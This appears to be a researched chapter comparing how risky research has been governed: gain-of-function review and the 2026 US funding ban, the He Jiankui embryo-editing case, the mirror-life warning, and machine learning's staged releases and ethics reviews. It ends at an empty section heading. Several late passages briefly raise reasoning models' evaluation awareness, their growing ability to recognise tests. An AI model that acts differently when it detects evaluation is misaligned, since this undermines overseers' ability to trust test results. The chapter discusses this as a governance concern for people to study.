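The group was therefore willing to refuse projects, but it saw very few. According to Epstein, the low number surprised the people who had helped write the policy. He contrasts it with a survey in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might generate such pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition. If they did understand it, most of the research was not being reviewed.

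Fauci's institute, which had funded the original ferret studies, first decided which of its own projects to refer to the HHS group for review. A referral could delay or end work that the institute already wanted to support, so it was likely to be biased toward finding that a project needed no review. The National Security Agency's bias in 1981 ran in the opposite direction. The HHS group was meant to be more independent, but it belonged to the same department and saw only what the institute sent.

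In 2023 the GAO found no clear standard for "reasonably anticipated". U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* quotes Mary Denigan-Macauley, who directs the GAO's work on public health, as saying of the reviewers that "we don't have assurance that they're seeing all of them". U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group, but the GAO repeated the underlying concern in its own 2026 report.

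Outsiders also learned little about how the group reached its decisions. The two approved projects were at the laboratories in Wisconsin and the Netherlands where the controversy had started. HHS did not announce the approvals, and the public learned of them from *Science*. After critics protested in *The Washington Post*, HHS and the NIH publicised the projects but not the risk reviews, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*. The official list now gives the outcomes with very brief reasons. In 2023 the GAO asked HHS to disclose what expertise the reviewers had and how they applied the criteria, but HHS had not done so by December 2025.

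### Which experiments to cover

Much of the trouble came from the phrase "gain of function". Biologists use it for any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and most such changes have nothing to do with pandemics. But the public often used it to mean only the most dangerous experiments.

At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the NIH had funded gain-of-function research at a laboratory in Wuhan, China, and Fauci denied it. Epstein attributes this part of their dispute to different definitions of "gain-of-function". Paul meant any research that made a virus more dangerous, which the Wuhan work had done, while Fauci meant research that required P3CO review, which the NIH had decided the Wuhan work did not. However, the NIH had told the researchers to stop and report back if any altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

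Each new policy changed which experiments were covered.

| Rule | Research covered | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' pause, 2012 | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | Left out every other virus |
| General policy, 2012 | Any of seven effects in any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins | Treated possible pandemics like lesser dangers |
| HHS rules, 2013 | Making H5N1 spread through the air between mammals | HHS had to add another bird flu strain, H7N9, within six months |
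| Funding pause, 2014 | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible | Still depended on a list of viruses |
| P3CO, 2017 | Enhanced pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Exempted vaccine development and disease surveillance, and led to few reviews |
| Combined policy, 2024 | Enhanced pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably and cause at least moderate disease | Left out pathogens made from harmless microbes or designed from scratch |

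A list is easy to apply, but it omits pathogens that nobody has thought to include. From 2017 the main test was what the resulting pathogen could do, whatever the researchers had started with. This closed many gaps but required researchers to predict the result of an experiment before doing it. Some objected that if they could predict the result, they would not need the experiment. Epstein replies that any rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment must rely on a forecast. A rule for AI reasoning research would have the same problem, since developers often discover what a training method has taught a model only after using it.

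The 2024 policy was meant to make the forecast less arbitrary. A result was "reasonably anticipated" if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excluded results they thought possible but highly unlikely. The policy also removed the exemptions for vaccines and surveillance, because a dangerous virus is just as dangerous when it is made for a good purpose. But Epstein finds it difficult to explain why the policy dropped the condition that the pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. Without that condition, a researcher could argue that knowledge from a purely speculative virus might someday be valuable enough to justify making it.

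### The funding ban of 2026

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. That same week, President Trump issued an executive order that called for a replacement policy and, in the meantime, a halt to funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". In June the NIH began ending support for such projects in "countries of concern" and countries with inadequate oversight, and suspending the rest. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the government suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

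The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if that outcome "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or immunity, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The policy drops the earlier list of pathogens and also covers threats to animals and crops. Purely computational research is mostly exempt.

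If a project might meet this definition, a new independent board must review it before an agency can fund it. The rules for this board address several complaints about P3CO. The board must publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report publicly on its recommendations each year. It may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their projects are not covered, so it does not have to rely on funding agencies to find every case. Researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

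The definition is still hard to apply. Under a footnote, possible medical benefits should be weighed against the possible harm, so two reviewers could agree on what an experiment would do and still disagree about whether the ban covers it. Lipsitch said agencies could implement the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was intended to discourage infectious disease research in general. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned the ban would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

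Agencies were supposed to set up the board by mid-October 2026 and issue guidance to research institutions by mid-November. The NIH stated in *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* that the research flagged in 2025 would remain paused until the agency set its own requirements. It had apparently not published them by early December.

Journals are still largely free to choose which papers they accept, because the policy only suggests that they consider stricter review for potentially dangerous work. Privately funded laboratories are also largely outside the ban. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must report any privately funded work of this kind each year, but the government can only encourage other laboratories to follow similar procedures. Stopping such research everywhere in the country would require a new law.

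## Edited embryos and mirror life

The influenza researchers paused only after two groups had made the viruses that alarmed people. Biologists have twice tried to act before anyone had created what they feared. In 2015 they agreed that nobody should yet create a genetically edited baby, and within three years a Chinese scientist had done it. In December 2024 another group asked scientists not to create mirror life, meaning organisms made of mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Nobody appears to be trying to build such an organism now, but nobody yet knows how, so this norm has been much easier to follow than the one against edited babies.

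### What the 2015 summit agreed

Genome editing changes DNA at a chosen place in a living cell. CRISPR, which researchers introduced in 2012, made this cheap and easy enough for ordinary laboratories. When doctors edit a sick adult's blood cells, the patient's children don't inherit the change. Heritable, or germline, editing alters an embryo's DNA, and the change can reach every cell, including future eggs or sperm, so the person's descendants may inherit it.

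UNESCO's bioethics committee opposed heritable gene editing in October 2015. According to UN News (2015), the committee accepted editing to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, but thought that changes passed to descendants would threaten people's equal dignity and revive eugenics. Two months later, American, British and Chinese science academies held an international summit in Washington, and its organisers were more permissive. They wrote that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed on the proposed use, but that laboratory research on embryos could continue if nobody used them to start a pregnancy.

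The organisers did not say who would decide when these conditions had been met. The influenza researchers' pause had left this open too.

### He Jiankui and the people he told

In November 2018, as a second summit opened in Hong Kong, He Jiankui of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. He said he had edited twin girls, Lulu and Nana, to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). He had tried to disable a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing sperm before fertilisation. His data also showed that one twin still had an unedited copy of the gene. The editing therefore exposed the children to unknown risks for very little medical benefit.

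Several American scientists had known about He's plans. Emails obtained by the Associated Press show that Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018. Mello told He that he was risking the child's health and asked not to be kept informed, but remained an adviser until the news broke. Stephen Quake, Matthew Porteus and William Hurlbut of Stanford University had also talked with He about his work. A university review cleared all three in 2019. It found that they had expressed serious concerns to He and, when he went ahead anyway, had urged him to follow proper scientific practice.

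These scientists disapproved of the project in private, but none raised a public alarm. The 2015 summit had not given them anywhere to report it. A scientist in their position might reasonably have worried about the patients' privacy, or assumed that a Chinese hospital or ministry was already supervising the work. In 2021 advisers to the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended a confidential way to report such experiments. The American rules on recombinant DNA also depended on tips, but the United States had an office that received them and could suspend a grant.

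He Jiankui's experiment violated China's 2003 guidelines, which carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, and sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. He has since left prison and continues to work on gene editing without government support, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), a summary of a talk by the Stanford lawyer Henry Greely.

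### The argument over a moratorium

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* explains that they wanted countries to agree not to allow pregnancies with edited embryos unless certain conditions were met, rather than ban them permanently. The group suggested allowing none for an initial period of perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow them if it gave public notice, assessed the case openly and established that its own society broadly agreed. Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, strongly supported the proposal.

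Two signatories of the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA took opposite sides in the dispute. Paul Berg signed the *Nature* article, while David Baltimore, who had chaired both summits, opposed a formal moratorium because he thought firm rules would be hard to change as the science advanced. Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, preferred strict regulation because she thought a moratorium could last indefinitely without offering a route to responsible use. Others argued that scientists already agreed not to proceed, so a new declaration would add nothing.

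He Jiankui's case counts against that last argument. A clearer rule might not have stopped him, since he had already ignored China's guidelines. But the people he confided in would have known he was breaking an international agreement, and might have been less inclined to treat the matter as his own decision.

In May 2025, after a conference in Washington that March, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and two scientific societies took up the idea again and called for a ten-year worldwide halt to heritable editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They cited the lack of evidence that it was safe, the small number of patients who might need it, and the absence of ethical agreement, according to ISCT (2025), one of the two societies. The statement has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures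 (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*).

The three organisations represent people who develop gene therapies for existing patients. These developers give up little by opposing embryo editing, and a scandal involving edited children could damage public trust in their treatments. Their support shows that much of the field agrees, but those who want to edit embryos are the people who most need to accept the norm.

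Some of those people now run companies. In late 2025 a San Francisco company, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Its co-founder Lucas Harrington had trained in Doudna's laboratory. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company led by Cathy Tie that is testing ways to repair disease-causing genes. These companies say they want to establish safety first, which is one of the two conditions the 2015 summit set, so they have not broken the norm as the summit stated it.

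In November 2025, in response to news of such commercial efforts, the societies restated their position in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) and rejected the claim that the technology was ready. The evidence still supports them. In June 2026, *Chemical & Engineering News* reported, in an article that ISCT lists, that base editing, a more precise technique that changes single letters of DNA, had corrected some mutations in human embryos and created others. Smith and Hunt (2026) add in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* that edits may reach only some of an embryo's cells and that any mistake could affect later generations.

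US law currently does more to prevent edited babies than the societies can. Since December 2015, Congress has used annual budget laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A company could still look for a country with looser rules.

### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, a property chemists call chirality. Life uses almost entirely one form of each. Its proteins are made of "left-handed" building blocks and its DNA of "right-handed" ones. A mirror cell would use the opposite forms of all these molecules.

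A mirror cell should work much like an ordinary cell, because its parts would fit one another. Similarly, a bolt with a reversed thread works in a nut with a reversed thread, but neither fits standard hardware. The danger comes from the mirror cell's similar mismatch with the rest of life.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), written by 38 scientists and published in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report, explains why mirror bacteria could be dangerous. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect mirror bacteria or might respond too weakly. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and healthy people usually clear them. If the body could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host. Animals and plants could be vulnerable for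 the same reason.

Outside the body, viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble using some foods, but others have no handedness, and the authors think nature has enough of these for some mirror bacteria to grow. The authors could not rule out a mirror species spreading through many ecosystems and killing a large share of plants and animals, including people.

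Adamala and colleagues also considered the safeguard biologists adopted at Asilomar, which was to use weakened organisms that cannot survive outside the laboratory. They rejected it because a weakened mirror bacterium might evolve to overcome its weakness, and because another scientist could fairly easily remove the weakness once the bacterium had been built. Medicines might protect some people, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean.

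The scientists found few benefits to weigh against these risks. Mirror proteins break down slowly in the body and provoke a weaker immune response, so they could make long-lasting drugs. A mirror bacterium might manufacture such proteins, but chemists can make them in other ways. The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

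The argument is plausible, but its main steps are predictions about an organism that does not exist. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but that the evidence on immune evasion is less certain. Some sugars that help the immune system tell the body's own cells from foreign ones already occur in both mirror-image forms in different species. *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026) summarises an American workshop in September 2025 at which speakers disagreed about how well mirror cells would survive in nature. One speaker said that natural barriers might prevent anyone from building them.

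Researchers can test part of the argument safely, for instance by exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules without making anything that reproduces. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, told Ireland that this was the next big thing to check. But a reassuring result from single molecules would not show how a whole organism might behave.

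### Scientists who gave up the goal

The warning carried unusual weight because some of the scientists behind it had wanted to create mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota and the warning's first author, had been working towards a mirror cell, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. She abandoned that aim after studying the risks. The warning does not name the others, but it states that mirror bacteria had been a long-term goal for some of the group and that most of the group had at first been sceptical of the danger.

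Synthetic biologists changed their minds about mirror cells partly because they talked to people in other fields. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* describes how their enthusiasm faded when they discussed the idea with specialists such as Deepa Agashe, who studies bacterial evolution. They knew how one might build a mirror cell but needed ecologists and immunologists to work out what it might do if it escaped.

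Public funders supported the goal until recently. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave the University of California, San Diego, and Yale University nearly $4 million to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Ireland adds that Chinese and European funders backed related work, and that researchers have since scaled back or abandoned these projects.

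### What followed the warning

Several American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, or that the synthetic biology they support should avoid enabling it. One of them, Renaissance Philanthropy, explained its refusal in November 2025. Britain's main public funder only added mirror biology to a list of research topics that people might misuse.

The scientists also took the question to meetings in Paris, Manchester and Washington, and planned another in Singapore for autumn 2026. One appeal from the 2025 anniversary meeting at Asilomar repeated the request not to create mirror life without convincing evidence of safety. UNESCO's bioethics committee, which had opposed heritable editing ten years earlier, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards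 well before mirror life becomes possible. The US National Academies hosted the Washington workshop but have not taken a position, and their published summary presents the views of individual speakers.

These responses are less independent than they may appear. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit advised by eleven of the *Science* article's authors, requested the National Academies' workshop. It also provides staff support for an international policy group, described in Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, that has yet to publish its recommendations. At a Geneva event covered in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), participants discussed how philanthropies concerned with existential risk had funded much of the recent alarm, while ordinary science agencies had funded the early research. The warning may still be right, but these connections are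 a good reason for immunologists without ties to the fund to test it.

No country appears to have passed a law specifically against mirror life. Fady was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not at least declared a moratorium on work leading directly to it, a request he considered uncontroversial. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Ireland that many scientists and officials initially thought self-regulation would be enough. When her team walked them through scenarios of how someone might build a mirror organism, many decided existing controls were inadequate.

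Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, recommend starting on laws and treaties now because they take so long. They also want the United States to commit publicly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so, and to work with China from the beginning. The Carnegie group includes several Chinese scientists, among them Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University, who also signed the *Science* article.

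### Where the line should fall

Almost everyone in the debate agrees that work on individual mirror molecules should continue and that nobody should now build a mirror organism. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes the molecules as "not a focus of concern", though perhaps not free of risk. The hard question is how far researchers may go beyond individual molecules towards a mirror organism.

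Adamala and colleagues would stop researchers from making a complete set of mirror genes, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They would not restrict most research on mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells, but they suggest monitoring purchases of some mirror ingredients.

The main disagreement concerns the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror proteins far more conveniently than chemists can. It would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. WHO notes that some scientists consider making a mirror ribosome a red line. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept one that researchers never put into a living or synthetic cell. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a similar division at another meeting, where some participants saw promise for medicine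 and manufacturing in mirror systems that copy themselves, and others thought nobody should build them.

A ban on mirror organisms alone would be easy to understand and would barely hinder medicine, but it would apply only at the last step, when many laboratories might already have the necessary parts. A ban on mirror ribosomes would leave a much wider margin of safety, but drug developers would lose a useful tool because others might misuse it.

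Some participants at the Washington workshop wanted to agree on technical milestones at which everyone would stop and examine the evidence. Another speaker thought it was too early to choose specific safeguards. Kalra and colleagues warn against relying on rules that adapt as the science develops, because there may be few reliable warning signs and the first successful experiment could already be impossible to contain. The recombinant DNA rules started out strict and loosened as biologists gained experience with the organisms, but mirror life researchers would have to get whatever reassurance they could before making the organism.

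### Why one norm broke and the other has held

He Jiankui could use established methods. By 2018 CRISPR was routine, fertility clinics handled embryos every day, and a small team could combine the two techniques in secret. A mirror cell would require several major advances, and Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that one is perhaps 10 to 30 years away. A scientist who wanted to defy the warning today would need a large budget, many collaborators and probably more than a decade, during which colleagues and funders would have many chances to object. AI could shorten that time by speeding up laboratory work.

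For the same reason, many laboratories in many countries could edit an embryo, while only a few groups had made mirror cells a goal. A norm against editing embryos would work only if nearly all of those laboratories accepted it. Several members of the mirror-cell groups helped write the warning, and when they changed their minds, the effort to make mirror cells lost much of the relevant expertise.

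The mirror-life researchers also gave up fairly little by stopping. Adamala could keep building ordinary synthetic cells, and chemists could keep making mirror drugs. But a scientist who wanted to be the first to edit a baby had no other project that offered the same fame.

Embryo editing also has customers, whereas no patients are waiting for mirror bacteria. Some couples carry serious genetic diseases and want healthy children who are biologically their own. Most can already use in vitro fertilisation and choose an embryo without the disease, but this does not work for everyone. Companies may also hope to sell editing for other purposes later. At the Geneva event, Adam Day of the United Nations University observed that governments often regulate a technology seriously only after markets have come to depend on it.

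In all these respects, reasoning research is closer to embryo editing than to mirror life. Many groups can already train reasoning models, their employers sell the results, and a researcher who stopped would give up work that journals and companies reward. A norm against developing an ability that no model has yet would be easier to adopt, but only if researchers could identify the steps that lead to it.

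The mirror life norm could still fail. Kalra and colleagues expect that someone might pursue mirror life because they reject the warnings, trust their own safeguards or want a weapon. Commercial pressure is more likely to begin with work on the mirror ribosome, which a drug company could have a legitimate reason to take further than Adamala and her co-authors may want.

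## Impact statements and staged release in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have mostly tried milder measures than the biologists' pauses. In 2019 OpenAI released a language model in stages over nine months so that people could prepare for its misuse. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the harm their work might do. Neither measure stopped any line of research, and most authors wrote only a short paragraph. Stanford University went further and withheld grant money until researchers completed a review, and more than half of those surveyed said the review had influenced their plans.

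### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in four sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It published a paper about all four but released only the smallest and withheld the training data. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, lists the four steps of the release.

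| Date | Model released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million parameters | A paper and a blog post |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Sample text from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August 2019 | 774 million | The first version of the report |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as an attempt to allow time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI used some of that time to work with research groups at four American institutions. Its standard agreement gave a partner access to a withheld model for research. In return, the partner had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and could not publish without OpenAI's approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.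 The agreement was binding, unlike the 1981 scheme, which let cryptographers ignore the National Security Agency's advice.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University picked the most readable fake news stories from each model and asked people whether they were credible. People found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two larger models scored about 75%, much the same as real *New York Times* articles. In a second study, which used stories that weren't hand-picked, going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million. Releasing the largest model therefore seemed unlikely to add much danger.

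Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it could produce ideologically consistent propaganda. The retraining also made the text harder for an existing detector to recognise. The detector caught only a small percentage of the generated text, but it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. It could still help expose an account that posted large amounts of generated text, because a few flagged posts would be good grounds for suspicion.

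OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. It saw people discussing misuse, but little sign that they had the skill or firm plans to carry it out. OpenAI attributed this talk to press coverage of its announcement, and the talk had declined by mid-May. It acknowledged that it could not observe skilled criminals or state agencies this way, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

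### Replications and criticism

Students soon built their own versions of GPT-2. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his replication but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that keeping the largest model secret would no longer stop a motivated group, since OpenAI had already described the method and released smaller versions.

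This makes the lack of visible misuse hard to interpret. OpenAI's caution may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous. The Brown model had been public for about three months when OpenAI released its own largest version, so secrecy can't fully explain the lack of misuse.

Some researchers objected from the start. Anima Anandkumar, then at the California Institute of Technology and the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of hyping the model, spreading fear and making it harder for scientists to reproduce results. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built a fake-news generator called Grover, argued that releasing such models helps defenders, because Grover could recognise text from Grover models with 92% accuracy. OpenAI's evidence weakens that argument, because its best detector recognised text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy even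 though it used a different kind of model. Defenders need samples of a model's text to train such a detector, but a developer can publish those without releasing the model.

Staged release also lets the developer choose who may study a model. An outside researcher who reports something unflattering may fear losing access to the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* therefore suggests that a neutral board decide who gets early access.

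Defenders of staged release could point to other developers who became more careful. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Grover in stages, and Hugging Face kept some of its models private. Before its announcement, however, OpenAI did not know how soon other laboratories might build something similar, and most of them would not say how far their replications had got. In its report, OpenAI asked laboratories to talk to one another before publishing, much as Szilard had asked physicists to do in 1939.

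A staged release works only while the developer controls the model. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that someone leaked the weights after 12 days. In 2026 the frontier labs generally keep their weights private and stage access instead. Anthropic, for example, offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April, and in June launched a model of the same class for general use with added safeguards.

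### What authors wrote in their impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering possible good and bad consequences for society. The section did not count towards the page limit. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the question did not apply.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement had 169 words, about seven sentences, and the shortest read "Not applicable". About 10% of authors opted out this way. The share was 25% in theory and 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis.

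Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative" per statement, though they call this a crude measure. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues had earlier read a sample of 300 statements more closely, and according to Ashurst and colleagues' summary, 24% of these discussed bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy, and 10% the environment. Some authors left out harms altogether or considered only effects on their own technical field.

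These topics were already familiar. An open question about society works well for collecting concerns that a field already recognises, but it would be less likely to lead someone writing a paper on logical deduction to consider evaluation awareness.

Authors also had little reason to put much effort into their impact statements. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed researchers for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020). More than 75% of those who had submitted papers believed the statements played no part in the decision, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge the statements. Nearly half finished theirs in under an hour, and only a small minority took two hours or more.

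Some authors did take the exercise seriously. Three quarters of authors working on theory wrote a statement even though NeurIPS had told them they could decline, and 16% of survey respondents sought outside help. Ashurst and colleagues caution that a single year with little guidance could not show what the requirement might have achieved. In 2021, after consulting authors, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that asks, among many other things, whether the paper discusses possible negative effects on society.

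### How often ethics reviewers intervened

In 2020, NeurIPS also gave a separate ethics review to the thirteen papers that had strong technical reviews and that a reviewer had flagged as ethically worrying. According to the organisers' account, quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), NeurIPS rejected four of them on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions, such as removing a problematic dataset or discussing risks more clearly.

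From 2021 ethics reviewers examined flagged papers whatever their technical merit. The table combines the organisers' reports for the next three years.

| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022, main and datasets tracks | 10,858 | 500 | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for 4 datasets papers |
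| 2023, main and datasets tracks | 13,321 | 502 | None given |

The figure of 500 comes from *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022). NeurIPS (2023) later gave a preliminary count of 474 for 2022. Based on that count, the share of papers flagged fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023, which the organisers interpreted as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously.

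That conclusion depends on reviewers flagging papers consistently, and in 2021 they did not. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji et al., 2021) describes an experiment in which two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an average overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 ÷ 882). The committees therefore agreed more than chance would predict, but whether a paper received an ethics review still depended heavily on who read it.

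Reviewers also missed papers that the organisers thought they should have flagged. The organisers found some of these late in the process by searching for keywords, such as the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn. In 2022 reviewers flagged many other papers unnecessarily, as 103 of the 419 flagged in the main track had no apparent ethical problem.

The organisers wanted to get authors to think about their work and improve it rather than to police the field, so counting rejections is not entirely fair. Authors replied to 31% of the ethics reviews in 2021, and some made significant improvements. Ethics reviewers sometimes asked for further experiments, a different dataset or limits on who could obtain the code. All eight papers accepted conditionally that year eventually appeared.

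### The conferences' rules in 2026

NeurIPS still requires the checklist and rejects papers that lack it without reviewing them. However, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its main track handbook that answering "no" to some of the checklist's questions is usually not a reason to reject a paper. Authors may discuss possible harms anywhere in the text, but the discussion now counts towards the page limit, so a careful paragraph about risk leaves less room for results.

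At NeurIPS, ethics reviewers can comment on a flagged paper but cannot reject it, though the program chairs can reject it in extreme cases. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says such rejections are rare and that in past cases it gave authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has a similar standard. Its *Research Ethics* expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks "directly associated" with their work and to discuss them thoughtfully, and strongly encourages them to propose remedies. ICML is stricter about matters that are easier to check. It automatically rejects papers in the wrong format and may reject every paper by a reviewer who neglects their duties.

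ICLR, which hosted the Rio workshop, requires authors to follow its code of ethics. Its 2026 author guide encourages them to add an ethics statement but does not require one.

A paper on reasoning could satisfy all these rules without mentioning situational awareness. NeurIPS does ask authors to consider side effects that could injure people, but the examples in its code mostly concern uses of a technology, such as fraud or surveillance, or how researchers treat the people in their data. An author could reasonably tell ICML that a model's growing ability to recognise tests was not "directly associated" with a new method for solving logic problems, especially while the evidence for that link remains mixed.

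### Stanford's review before funding

Conference reviewers see a project only when the research is nearly finished. By then the researchers have collected the data and trained the model, and can often do little more than add a paragraph. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review takes place before the work starts. Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues described its first year in *ESR: Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021).

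The review covers applicants for grants from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Applicants write a short statement describing the risks their project poses to society and how they will change the design to reduce those risks. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and can ask for changes or a discussion. The institute releases the money only after the researchers have completed this process.

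Stanford's panel was meant to ask how people would use the results of research. American universities already had review boards to protect people who take part in experiments, but under federal rules those boards are not supposed to consider the long-term effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A project to build a surveillance tool from public photographs might therefore face no serious questions from them about its uses.

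In its first year, the panel handled 41 proposals. It most often raised possible harm to minority groups, the need to consult a wider range of people, dual use, and unrepresentative data. In a survey of researchers who had been through the process, 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. All respondents said they would be willing to submit future projects.

These figures come from the people who designed the review, and researchers who depend on an institute for funding may hold back criticism of its procedures. "Influenced" could also cover changes as large as a new research question or as small as an extra meeting. Even so, researchers can act on advice about a design far more easily than on criticism of a finished paper.

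The panel has power only over applicants who need the money, so a professor with other funding can avoid it. The frontier labs don't need Stanford's grants, so only their own internal reviews could examine their projects this early. NeurIPS may deserve some indirect credit for these early reviews, since Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited its ethics review as an impetus for theirs.

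### Rules on AI use and the limit on submissions

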